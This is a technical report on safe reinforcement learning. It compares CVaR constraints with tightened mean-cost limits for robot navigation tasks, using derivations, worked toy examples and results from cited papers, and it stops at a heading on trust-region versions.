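# Whether CVaR constraints outperform tightened expected-cost limits in deep safe reinforcement learning

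## What do a mean-cost limit and a CVaR limit each ask of an agent?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate number for harm, the cost, and looks for an agent that earns a high reward while keeping its cost within a limit. Most methods limit the average cost per episode, which allows a few very bad episodes among many harmless ones. A designer worried about those episodes can either limit the average cost of the worst episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), or keep the ordinary average and set its limit lower than the task requires. Lowering the limit changes only one number, while constraining CVaR usually means changing the algorithm, so CVaR should offer some benefit that a lower limit does not.

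The running example here is a robot navigation task that Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It is part of Safety Gym, their suite of simulated environments. The robot earns reward by driving to one goal position after another, with circular hazards in between. The hazards are marks on the ground that the robot can drive through, but every time step inside one adds a cost of 1. An episode is one complete run of 1,000 steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout before each episode. The return, R, is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the episode cost, C, is the sum of the costs. Ray and colleagues allowed an average episode cost of 25, or 25 unsafe steps in 1,000.

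The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function and a budget, d. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. The standard problem is to find the policy π that solves

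$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C]\le d.$$

The condition on the right is the mean-cost constraint.

Designers use a constraint rather than a fixed penalty for every unsafe step because nobody knows the right penalty in advance. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred enormous costs, while with a weight of 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn reward. With a constraint, the designer instead specifies an acceptable outcome and the algorithm works out the trade-off.

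The mean is used largely because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the most popular formulations and point out that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return. Both are sums over time steps, so an algorithm can combine them into one signal and reuse its existing methods. But Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the mean does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones.

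### The average of the worst episodes

CVaR at tail mass α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. To estimate it, run the finished policy for N episodes, sort their costs from lowest to highest as $C_{(1)}\le\dots\le C_{(N)}$, and average the top k = αN of them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=N-k+1}^{N}C_{(i)}.$$

With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, the CVaR estimate is the average cost of the ten most costly episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this estimate in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They keep the budget of 25 and call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR is at or below that budget.

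In their example, the budget is 25, and a policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it passes the mean-cost test, but its ten worst episodes average 100, so it fails the CVaR test. A second policy that costs 20 in every episode has a mean and a CVaR of 20. It passes both tests, although it does twice as much harm on average as the first.

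Trained agents show the same gap. On PointGoal1, a goal-and-hazards task of the kind just described, Tetteh and Fleming evaluated three policies from CPO, a standard mean-cost method. The policies' mean cost averaged 19, while their CVaR averaged 139.

Ordinary variation in cost can push CVaR well above the mean, even without a few disasters. Kim and Oh (2023) argue this in *TRC* with two policies whose costs follow bell curves with the same mean and different variances. For a bell curve, CVaR at α = 0.1 lies about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If both policies average 20, a standard deviation of 2 gives a CVaR of about 23.5, and a standard deviation of 10 gives about 37.5. With a budget of 25, both policies meet a mean-cost limit, but only the steadier one meets a CVaR limit.

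At the same numerical limit, a CVaR constraint is at least as strict as a mean-cost constraint, because the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes cannot be lower than the average cost of all episodes. The two are the same at α = 1, where the "worst fraction" is every episode. A CVaR constraint still does not cap the cost of each episode. If ninety episodes cost 0, nine cost 10 and one costs 160, the CVaR is 25, so the policy counts as tail-safe under a limit of 25.

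How often a policy exceeds its budget and by how much are separate questions. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy problem with two time steps and a cost limit of 1.95. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for neither. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, which is within the limit. It breaks the limit in 81% of episodes, but only by 0.05. Tetteh and Fleming found the opposite pattern in one agent trained on a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards. It stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but its CVaR was still 116. CVaR reflects both frequency and severity, which is a good reason to prefer it to a plain count of violations.

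Papers define α in different ways. In this report, α is the tail mass, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10% of episodes. Yang and colleagues and Kim and Oh's original paper do the same. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use α for the confidence level, so the worst 10% is α = 0.9. Kim and Oh switched to a confidence-level formula in a follow-up, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023). Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, mix the two. Their formula treats α as a confidence level, but their prose describes the worst α-fraction of losses, so at α = 0.95 the formula averages the worst 5% while the prose describes the worst 95%.

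Two other differences affect comparisons between papers. Ying and colleagues constrain the CVaR of the return, not of a separate safety cost, so their method protects against episodes with unusually low reward. Kim and Oh constrain a discounted cost, in which later steps count for less. A robot that is unsafe on 2.5% of its steps, spread evenly, has an undiscounted cost of 25 over 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, its discounted cost is about 2.5. A limit of 25 in one paper may therefore permit a very different amount of unsafe behavior from a limit of 25 in another.

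### How training enforces a limit

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is an on-policy method: it learns only from episodes that the current policy has just produced. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to work in rounds. The algorithm collects a batch of experience and estimates each action's advantage, A, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of good actions and lowering that of bad ones. If r is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

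$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

Clipping is a substitute for a trust region and requires less computation, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes it. Trust regions are used because data from the old policy are a reliable guide only to policies that behave much like it. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, therefore maximises the estimated improvement while capping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far two probability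 distributions differ. The cap keeps one misleading batch of data from ruining a policy that took a long time to learn.

Neither PPO nor TRPO takes any account of safety costs. The usual way to add them is a Lagrangian multiplier, λ, which sets the weight on cost in the training objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d).$$

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* compares the multiplier λ to a fine for collisions in a self-driving car. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. After each batch, the algorithm changes λ in proportion to the observed mean cost minus the limit d, so λ rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under, but never drops below zero. PPO with such a multiplier is called PPO-Lagrangian. SAC-Lagrangian applies the same method to Soft Actor-Critic,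 an off-policy algorithm that reuses stored experience. The policy with 90 zero-cost episodes and ten that cost 100 has a mean cost of 10, which is 15 below the limit, so λ falls and training penalizes costs less than before, even though one episode in ten costs 100.

At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, searches a trust region around the current policy for the policy with the best estimated return whose estimated mean cost is within the limit. It computes the multiplier from scratch each time. PPO-Lagrangian instead adjusts its multiplier λ slowly from one update to the next, so λ can be too low for a while after the policy's costs suddenly rise. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost. The CVaR methods build on these two designs. TRC, by Kim and Oh, replaces CPO's mean-cost estimate with a CVaR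 estimate, and CPPO, by Ying and colleagues, adds to PPO a penalty on the worst sampled episodes.

Setting a cost limit does not guarantee that the trained policy will meet it. Ray and colleagues compared the methods across 18 Safety Gym environments, on a scale where unconstrained PPO exceeds the limit by 1.0. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by 0.026 and CPO by 0.593. CPO also kept 0.784 of unconstrained PPO's return, compared with 0.24 for PPO-Lagrangian, as one would expect from an agent that is not really obeying its limit. Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO enforced constraints better than the Lagrangian approach on their own, easier tasks. A comparison of methods therefore needs to report each policy's realised mean cost as well as its limit.

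### Lowering the limit instead

A designer who wants a CVaR of at most 25 but has only a mean-cost method can train with a tightened limit, d', below 25, and then check the finished policy's CVaR against the original limit. Tetteh and Fleming ran this test with limits of 25, 10 and 5. Similar safety margins go back at least to CPO. Achiam and colleagues added a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost signal, so that CPO constrained an overestimate of the cost. This generally helped the policy stay within its true limit, but the margin was meant to absorb approximation error in the mean, not to control the worst episodes.

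A tightened mean-cost limit can reduce tail risk by making high-cost episodes rarer. If the policy with ten episodes of cost 100 cuts them to two, its mean falls to 2 and its CVaR to 20, so it becomes tail-safe even though the limit constrains only the mean. But a limit of 10 still allows the original policy, whose mean is exactly 10, and excludes the steady policy that costs 20 in every episode, which was already tail-safe. Whether tightening helps therefore depends on which policies are available in the task.

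The claim that CVaR constraints "outperform" tightened limits can mean different things. One is that a CVaR method achieves a lower CVaR when both kinds of method are trained with the same numerical limit, such as 25, and compared on their worst episodes. The CVaR method should do better in this comparison because its constraint is stricter. If it does worse, that suggests a problem with the estimate or the optimisation.

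Outperforming could also mean reaching a tail-safe policy with less effort, counted in training runs, data and tuning. Either approach could have the advantage here. A CVaR method can use the budget directly, while tightening requires a search for a d' that works. But a tail estimate at α = 0.1 uses only a tenth of the episodes available for estimating the mean. This comparison matters to anyone with a fixed amount of compute, but it doesn't measure how good the resulting policy is.

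The remaining meaning of "outperform" is a higher return at the same CVaR, which would show that a CVaR constraint does more than make the agent cautious. Low CVaR alone is easy to achieve, because a robot that parks in a safe spot has a CVaR of zero but reaches no goals. A fair test varies each method's settings, records the best return it achieves at each level of CVaR, and compares the resulting return–CVaR frontiers. If tightened mean-cost limits trace the same frontier, the designer could have achieved the same safety and performance by lowering the mean-cost limit.

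## When can a lower mean-cost limit select the same policy as a CVaR limit?

A designer who lowers the mean-cost limit hopes that some limit d' will lead training to the policy that a CVaR constraint would have found. Whether such a d' exists is easiest to work out if we assume, for now, that training always finds the best policy its constraint permits. Any difference between the resulting policies then comes from the constraints, not from how well the algorithms learn.

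Wachi and colleagues say that one constrained problem transforms into another when the two constraints permit exactly the same policies, and they call a constraint a conservative approximation of another when it permits only some of the policies the other does. A lower mean-cost limit can select the same policy as a CVaR limit even when the two limits permit quite different sets of policies, as long as the same policy has the highest return in both sets.

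### How far the mean controls the tail

Safety costs are never negative, and that alone ties CVaR to the mean. Split a policy's episodes into the worst fraction α and the rest, and write $\bar C_{\text{rest}}$ for the average cost of the rest. The mean is the weighted average of the two groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\bar C_{\text{rest}}.$$

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use this split to confirm that CVaR is never below the mean. The split also gives a bound in the other direction. The milder episodes cannot average less than zero, so the mean is at least α times CVaR. Together,

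$$\mathbb{E}[C]\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.1, a policy's CVaR is between one and ten times its mean cost. More generally, any policy with a mean cost of at most αd meets a CVaR limit of d, whatever the distribution of its costs. If d is 25, the mean-cost limit is 2.5 at α = 0.1. It would be 12.5 if CVaR averaged over the worst half of episodes, and 0.25 if it averaged over the worst 1%.

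No looser mean limit gives the same guarantee. A policy that costs 26 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others has a mean of 2.6 and a CVaR of 26, just over budget. CVaR reaches its upper bound whenever all the cost falls in the worst fraction α of episodes. This usually harmless but occasionally terrible behavior is what leads people to consider CVaR. CVaR equals the mean when every episode costs the same.

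*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) treats CVaR as the worst average an adversary could produce by giving some episodes more weight and others less, with no episode's weight multiplied by more than 1/α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can multiply a bad episode's weight by at most ten, which is another way to see the factor of ten.

Trained agents cover most of this range. Tetteh and Fleming report ratios of CVaR to mean cost for SAC-Lagrangian on eight tasks, from 1.4 on Hopper, a simulated running task, to 9.5 on PointPush1, a navigation task. On PointPush1 the mean cost was 8, about a third of the budget, but CVaR was 76, about three times the budget.

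The guaranteed limit, 2.5, can be stricter than necessary. It rules out a policy that costs 3 in every episode, even though 3 is far below the budget of 25. The guarantee also depends on the policy's actual mean cost, so it no longer holds if training overshoots the limit. The lowest limit in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments was 5, twice the guaranteed level, so the inequality could not ensure tail safety there, and any they found had to come from the task.

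The same inequality bounds how much return a CVaR constraint can gain over a tighter mean-cost limit. Let F(x) be the highest expected return of any policy whose mean cost is at most x. Every policy with a mean cost of at most αd satisfies the CVaR limit, and every policy that satisfies the CVaR limit has a mean cost of at most d. The highest expected return under the CVaR limit therefore lies between F(αd) and F(d). If the agent loses little return when its mean-cost limit drops from d = 25 to αd = 2.5, a CVaR constraint can gain little over the tighter limit.

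This is plausible in Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, where the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold. A robot that stays just below the threshold has a mean cost and a CVaR of zero and still covers ground. In tasks that involve driving among hazards, however, the goals may be in places where some cost is hard to avoid, and F(2.5) could then be far below F(25).

### When the two limits permit the same policies

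Suppose that every available policy has episode costs that follow a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Kim and Oh build TRC on the formula for this case:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+k\sigma,\qquad k=\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is its cumulative probability. At α = 0.1, k is about 1.755.

If σ is the same for all policies, the CVaR limit is simply a lower mean limit:

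$$\mu+k\sigma\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\mu\le d-k\sigma.$$

With σ = 5, a CVaR limit of 25 permits exactly the policies with a mean cost of at most 16.2. Training with a mean-cost limit of d' = 16.2 would therefore give the same policy without estimating the tail.

The equivalence does not require a constant spread, which is a strong assumption. If σ is always half of μ, CVaR is about 1.88 times the mean, so a CVaR limit of 25 is the same as a mean limit of 13.3. The equivalence holds even if σ falls as μ rises, provided it falls by less than 0.57 (that is, 1/k) for each extra unit of mean cost. It requires only that policies with a higher mean also have a higher CVaR, so that both measures rank the policies in the same order.

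The equivalence fails when a policy with a lower mean cost has a higher CVaR. The earlier bell-curve policy, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, stays within the CVaR budget, but one with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 has a CVaR of about 32.6, which exceeds it. Any mean limit loose enough to permit the first policy also permits the second.

The bell curve is only a convenience here. Real episode costs cannot be negative, and Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that a bell curve can badly understate the chance of a very costly episode. The general relationship needs no particular distribution. Define a policy's margin as the gap between its CVaR and its mean:

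$$m(\pi)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_\pi)-\mathbb{E}[C_\pi].$$

Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_\pi)\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}[C_\pi]\le d-m(\pi).$$

A CVaR constraint is thus a mean-cost limit whose safety margin depends on the policy, while tightening applies the same margin, d − d', to every policy. The policy that costs 20 in every episode has a margin of zero, so its mean-cost limit is the full budget of 25. The policy with 90 harmless episodes and ten that cost 100 has a margin of 90, so its limit is −65, which is impossible to meet.

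The margin also affects updates to the multiplier λ. Keswani and colleagues prove that, at the same numerical limit, updating λ from CVaR raises it at least as much, or lowers it at most as much, as updating it from the mean. The two violations differ by exactly m(π). If the margin were 8.8 for every policy, as in the bell-curve example with σ = 5, each update to λ would be the same as under a mean limit of 16.2.

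Margins vary widely among real agents, even on one task. In Tetteh and Fleming's evaluation of PointGoal1, CPO's policies had a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139, a margin of 120. Those of TRPO-Lagrangian, which is TRPO with a multiplier on cost, had a mean of 47 and a CVaR of 110, a margin of 63. CPO therefore had the worse tail despite having less than half the mean cost. It also earned very little return, 2.9 against 25.7, so its policies may reflect failed training more than the best the task allows. Still, it would be unwise to assume that lowering the mean always lowers the tail.

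### When no lower limit finds the CVaR choice

Different margins matter only if they change which policy is selected, as can happen in a task with three available policies. Policy A drives straight from goal to goal and occasionally spends a long time in a hazard. Policy B takes a slower route that briefly enters a hazard every time. Policy C stays parked. A and B have the same costs as the two policies introduced earlier, the budget is 25, and α = 0.1.

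| Policy | Return | Episode cost | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 in 90% of episodes, 100 in 10% | 10 | 100 |
| B | 25 | 20 in every episode | 20 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 in every episode | 0 | 0 |

A CVaR limit of 25 rules out A and leaves B as the best policy, with a return of 25. The designer can get a slightly higher return by mixing policies, so that the agent draws one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If it draws A with probability p and B otherwise, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is 20 + 80p. This reaches the limit of 25 at p = 1/16, which gives a return of 25.3.

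No mean-cost limit selects B. A limit of 10 or more permits A, which has the highest return, and a limit below 10 excludes both A and B. If the agent has to pick a single policy, tightening the limit can produce only one tail-safe result, the parked robot.

Mixing policies recovers some return under the lower mean-cost limit. With a limit of 2.5, the best option is to run A in a quarter of episodes and park in the rest. One episode in forty then costs 100, the worst tenth average 25, and the return is 7.5. Running A more often would break the CVaR limit. The mean-cost limit equals αd here because all of this mixture's cost falls within its worst tenth of episodes, which is when the inequality is tight. With mixing, the return is therefore 25.3 under the CVaR limit and 7.5 under the mean-cost limit. Without mixing, the returns are 25 and 0.

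Changing the multiplier in a mean-cost Lagrangian would not rank B above A either. A scores 30 − 10λ and B scores 25 − 20λ, so A scores higher for every λ ≥ 0. When λ exceeds 3, parking scores higher than both.

Suppose instead that B's route crosses the hazard for only 5 steps. Its return is still 25, and its mean cost and CVaR are now both 5. Without mixing, B is again the best policy under the CVaR limit, and any mean-cost limit from 5 up to just under 10 also selects it. With mixing, the best policy that meets the CVaR limit uses A in about 21% of episodes and B in the rest, for a return of 26.05 and a mean cost of 6.05. Training with d' = 6.05 selects the same mixture. The CVaR constraint no longer has an advantage, even though A's rare disasters are unchanged, because B now has a lower mean cost than A as well as a lower CVaR.

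The change happens when B's mean cost passes about 8.3, at least if the agent may mix policies. Mixtures of A and C earn 3 units of return per unit of mean cost, so they match B's return of 25 at a mean cost of about 8.3. If B's mean cost were 9, running A in 90% of episodes and C in the rest would earn 27 at the same mean cost. A mean-cost limit of 9 would then select that mixture, which has a CVaR of 90, instead of B.

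### The frontier condition

To see what separates the two versions of the example, plot each policy as a point, with its mean cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. The frontier is the curve F(x), the highest return at each level of mean cost. Tightening can recover a policy π* only if π* lies on this frontier:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*}]=F\big(\mathbb{E}[C_{\pi^*}]\big).$$

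Suppose some other policy had a higher return than π* at the same or a lower mean cost. Any limit d' that permitted π* would also permit that policy, and training to maximize return would select it instead. So no value of d' could select π*. In the first version of the example, A has a higher return than B at half the mean cost, which puts B well below the frontier. In the second version, B is on the frontier.

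The condition depends on return and mean cost, not on the size of the tail. Even if a task's worst episodes are extremely costly, tightening the mean-cost limit can still work if the policies that avoid those episodes also earn the highest return for their mean cost. A CVaR constraint has a real advantage only when a policy is worth choosing for its steadier costs even though another policy earns more return at the same mean cost.

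Being on the frontier is necessary but not sufficient for a lower mean-cost limit to select π*. If π* is on the frontier, a designer can set d' to its mean cost, and no permitted policy will have a higher return, but another policy might have the same return and mean cost. For example, suppose policy D has a return of 30 and a cost of 10 in every episode. It occupies the same point on the plot as A, but its CVaR is 10, while A's is 100. A mean-cost method doesn't distinguish between them, so which one it finds would depend on where training starts and how it explores.

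The condition can be tested on real agents by measuring the realised mean cost of a policy trained with a CVaR constraint, then training a mean-cost method with that value as its limit. If the second policy has a higher return but an unsafe tail, the CVaR policy was below the frontier, and its constraint limited tail risk in a way that this mean-cost limit could not. If the second policy matches the first in both return and CVaR, the designer could have used the simpler mean-cost method. The comparison depends on how well the agents are trained, since a mean-cost method that falls short of its own optimum will make the CVaR policy look better than it is.

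By definition, the best policy under a CVaR limit has the highest return of any policy that meets that limit. A policy found by tightening a mean-cost limit can therefore match that return, but not exceed it, if it meets the same CVaR limit. If an experiment finds that a tightened mean-cost method achieves a higher return at the same CVaR, the cause must be estimation, optimisation or tuning, or a difference between the quantity the CVaR method was trained on and the one used to evaluate it.

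### Why the cost so far can matter

The set of available policies also depends on what the agent can observe, and CVaR is more demanding than the mean in this respect. The reason is visible in a second formula for CVaR, which Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, take as their starting point:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

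The minimizing η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. (Setting η = 0 gives E[C]/α, which also yields the upper bound.) Once η is fixed, only the part of an episode's cost above η counts. If η is 25, an agent that has incurred no cost can incur 20 without affecting the tail, while for an agent that has already incurred 25, every further unit counts in full. The best action may therefore differ for the two agents even if they are in the same place with the same time left.

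Under a mean-cost constraint, each unit of cost counts the same whenever it occurs, so the cost an agent has already incurred doesn't affect what it should do next. A Markovian policy, which depends only on the current state (including the time remaining), can therefore be optimal.

For example, suppose an episode has two parts. In the first, the robot crosses difficult ground and incurs an unavoidable cost of 25 in one episode out of ten. In the second, it always reaches the same junction, where it can take a shortcut with a reward of 10 and a cost of 20, or a detour with no reward or cost. The CVaR limit is again 25 at α = 0.1.

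A robot that tracks its cost takes the shortcut only if the first part of the episode incurred no cost. Its episodes then cost 25 one time in ten and 20 otherwise, so its CVaR is 25 and its average return is 9. A robot that cannot see its past cost must take the shortcut with the same probability q every time it reaches the junction. It therefore sometimes adds the shortcut's cost to an already costly first part, which makes its CVaR 25 + 20q. It can meet the CVaR limit only with q = 0, which gives a return of zero.

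A robot that takes the shortcut at random 90% of the time has the same average return (9) and mean cost (20.5) as the other robot, but its CVaR is 43 rather than 25. As in the earlier tie problem, a mean limit of 20.5 permits the policy with the lower CVaR but does not favor it during training, even if the network can see the running total.

The standard remedy is to add the running total to the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs* describes how Bäuerle and Ott did this in 2011. The enlarged state holds everything relevant about the past, so the usual step-by-step methods for finding an optimal policy apply again. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same construction with accumulated cost. Another approach tracks a changing risk level between 0 and 1 instead of a total. Godbout and Durand explain why algorithms based on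 this idea can return the wrong policy, and they give a task in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting value of α.

Tangri and Calliess use the running total of cost in an on-policy trust-region method. They constrain the probability of exceeding a cost limit, rather than CVaR, by controlling the mean and variance of the episode cost. The variance depends on the square of the total cost. If the agent has already accumulated a cost of y, a further cost of c raises that square by c² + 2yc, so the first unit of cost in an episode adds 1 and the twenty-first adds 41. The current position and action don't determine this increase without y, so Tangri and Calliess also give y to the agent.

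Some problems don't need the extra input. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) studies an agent that decides only when to stop and receives a payoff that depends on the state when it stops. The paper proves that a rule based on the current state and time can be CVaR-optimal, because no payoff accumulates before the agent stops. The same reasoning should apply to a robot whose only possible cost is a crash that ends the episode. It does not apply to Safety Gym's navigation tasks, where costs add up over 1,000 steps.

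In practice, many CVaR methods leave the running total out. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, acknowledge that the optimal policy generally depends on history. They train Markovian policies anyway because these are simpler, and they cite several earlier papers in which such policies performed well. They also note a drawback of the basic form of the enlarged problem: the agent receives its only learning signal at the end of the episode. Kim and Oh likewise define TRC's policy as a choice of action given the current state.

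A CVaR method without the running total has fewer policies to choose from, so it may lose some or all of its theoretical advantage over tightening. In the junction example, it loses all of that advantage. The size of the loss in a navigation task is hard to say, since the robot's surroundings may offer some clue to how the episode has gone.

Giving an agent its remaining budget as an input doesn't guarantee a tail-safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming gave agents on PointGoal1 the fraction of the budget they had left, and replaced the task reward with a penalty once the budget ran out. They tried four combinations of budget and penalty, with one training run each, and none of the policies was tail-safe. The agents were trained with a penalty for exceeding the budget, not a CVaR constraint, so the result doesn't show what a CVaR method could do with the same information.

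## How does each method change what the agent learns from a bad episode?

The comparison so far assumed that training finds the best policy each limit permits. In practice, training adjusts the network slightly after each batch of episodes, so it matters how each method uses the bad episodes in a batch. Suppose an agent runs ten episodes of the hazard task, nine with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 100. The mean cost is 19, which is within the budget of 25, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, four times the budget.

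To lower the average of some penalty f(C), a policy-gradient algorithm makes each sampled episode less likely in proportion to its penalty. The rule comes from the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f(C)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(C)\,\nabla\log P(\text{episode})\big],$$

where ∇log P(episode) is the change in the network's parameters that would make the actions in that episode more likely. The number f(C) is the episode's weight, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose it. In the estimators that Tangri and Calliess analyse, the weight is the cost itself for a mean constraint and the excess over a threshold for a CVaR constraint.

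PPO-Lagrangian uses the mean-cost weight, f(C) = λC. Each ordinary episode gets a weight of 10λ and the costly one gets 100λ. With the limit at 25, the violation is 19 − 25 = −6, so λ falls and the next update penalizes cost less. With a tightened limit of d' = 10, the violation is +9 and λ rises. If λ rises from 0.1 to 1, the weights go from 1 and 10 to 10 and 100. The costly episode still counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, and no choice of d' changes that ratio.

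### CPPO's penalty on the tail

CPPO builds on the threshold formula for CVaR, so its weight is (λ/α) max(C − η, 0). Written for costs, one round of training goes like this:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the total cost of each.
2. Move the threshold η so that a fraction α of episodes lies above it:
$$\eta\leftarrow\eta-l_\eta\,\lambda\Big(1-\frac{\text{share of episodes with }C_i\ge\eta}{\alpha}\Big).$$
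3. Change the policy to earn more reward and to make the tail episodes less likely:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+l_\theta\Big[\nabla(\text{PPO reward objective})-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha N}\sum_i\max(C_i-\eta,0)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\text{episode }i)\Big].$$
4. Raise or lower the multiplier according to the estimated CVaR:
$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \lambda+l_\lambda\Big(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i\max(C_i-\eta,0)-d\Big)\Big).$$

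Here θ is the network's parameters and each l is a step size. On the ten-episode batch, a threshold that starts at zero rises until it is just past 10, then stops because exactly one episode in ten lies above it. The nine ordinary episodes get a weight of zero and the costly one gets 900λ. The CVaR estimate in step 4 is 10 + 90 = 100, so the violation is +75, compared with −6 when using the mean.

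Only the reward part of step 3 passes through PPO's clipping, so one very costly episode can move the policy further than clipping would normally allow. (Anyone implementing CPPO should follow the derivation in the main text of the paper by Ying and colleagues. The pseudo-code in its appendix prints the reward term with the wrong sign, which would train the agent to earn less.)

The threshold η can also settle where the costly episode has little weight. On this batch, exactly one episode exceeds the threshold for any η between 10 and 100, so every value in that range satisfies step 2. The CVaR estimate is 100 at both η = 10 and η = 99, but the costly episode exceeds the threshold by 90 in the first case and by only 1 in the second. If η fell to just below 100 after a run of worse episodes, λ would keep rising while the episode responsible for the violation had almost no weight. A larger batch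 with more varied costs reduces this problem because the gaps between costs are smaller.

The original CPPO constrains low returns instead of costs. Ying and colleagues also reset its limit every round to the average return of the worst K episodes in the previous round, with K/N somewhat larger than the tail fraction. They argue that a fixed limit makes little sense when returns keep improving during training. Resetting the limit this way would suit a safety budget poorly, because a policy that became more dangerous would get a looser limit. With K = 2, the ten-episode batch would set the next limit at 55.

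Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per method on each of five simulated locomotion tasks. CPPO earned a higher average return than PPO on all five, for example 182.5 against 122.0 on Swimmer, which they attribute to the penalty on low-return episodes. These results are encouraging for CPPO as an optimiser, but they don't show whether it avoids hazards. Kim and Oh, and later Tangri and Calliess, adapted CPPO to costs to use it as a baseline. Tangri and Calliess also added a proportional gain to the multiplier λ, so that it responds immediately to the size of the current violation.

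### Why two cost levels are not enough

On this batch, CPPO and PPO-Lagrangian produce expected updates in the same direction, even though CPPO penalizes only the costly episode and PPO-Lagrangian penalizes all ten. Adding the same number to every episode's weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible episodes must sum to one and no update can make all of them less likely. Subtracting 10λ from PPO-Lagrangian's weights therefore changes them from 10λ and 100λ to 0 and 90λ without affecting the expected update. CPPO's weights are 0 and 900λ, so its expected update is ten times as strong.

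PPO-Lagrangian could therefore make the same expected cost update with a λ ten times as large, and lowering the cost limit can increase λ. When episodes have only two possible costs, CVaR only makes the cost update larger.

Adding a third cost level shows how the methods differ. A second batch has six episodes of cost 0, three of cost 30 and one of cost 100. The mean is again 19, the CVaR is again 100, and the threshold can be 30. Compared with a cost-free episode, PPO-Lagrangian gives each episode of cost 30 an extra weight of 30λ and the episode of cost 100 an extra 100λ. CPPO gives them an extra 0 and 700λ. Tuning λ can't remove this difference, because PPO-Lagrangian gives the episodes of cost 30 extra weight at any positive λ.

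The difference matters when the agent can avoid very costly episodes by accepting a higher cost in the others. Suppose a slower route would give every episode a cost of 30. The mean would rise from 19 to 30, while the CVaR would fall from 100 to 30. A mean-cost penalty would therefore discourage this route, more strongly as λ grows, while a CVaR penalty would encourage it. The same problem appeared in the earlier example, where no lower mean-cost limit could select the steady policy, but here it affects training.

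### The trust-region versions

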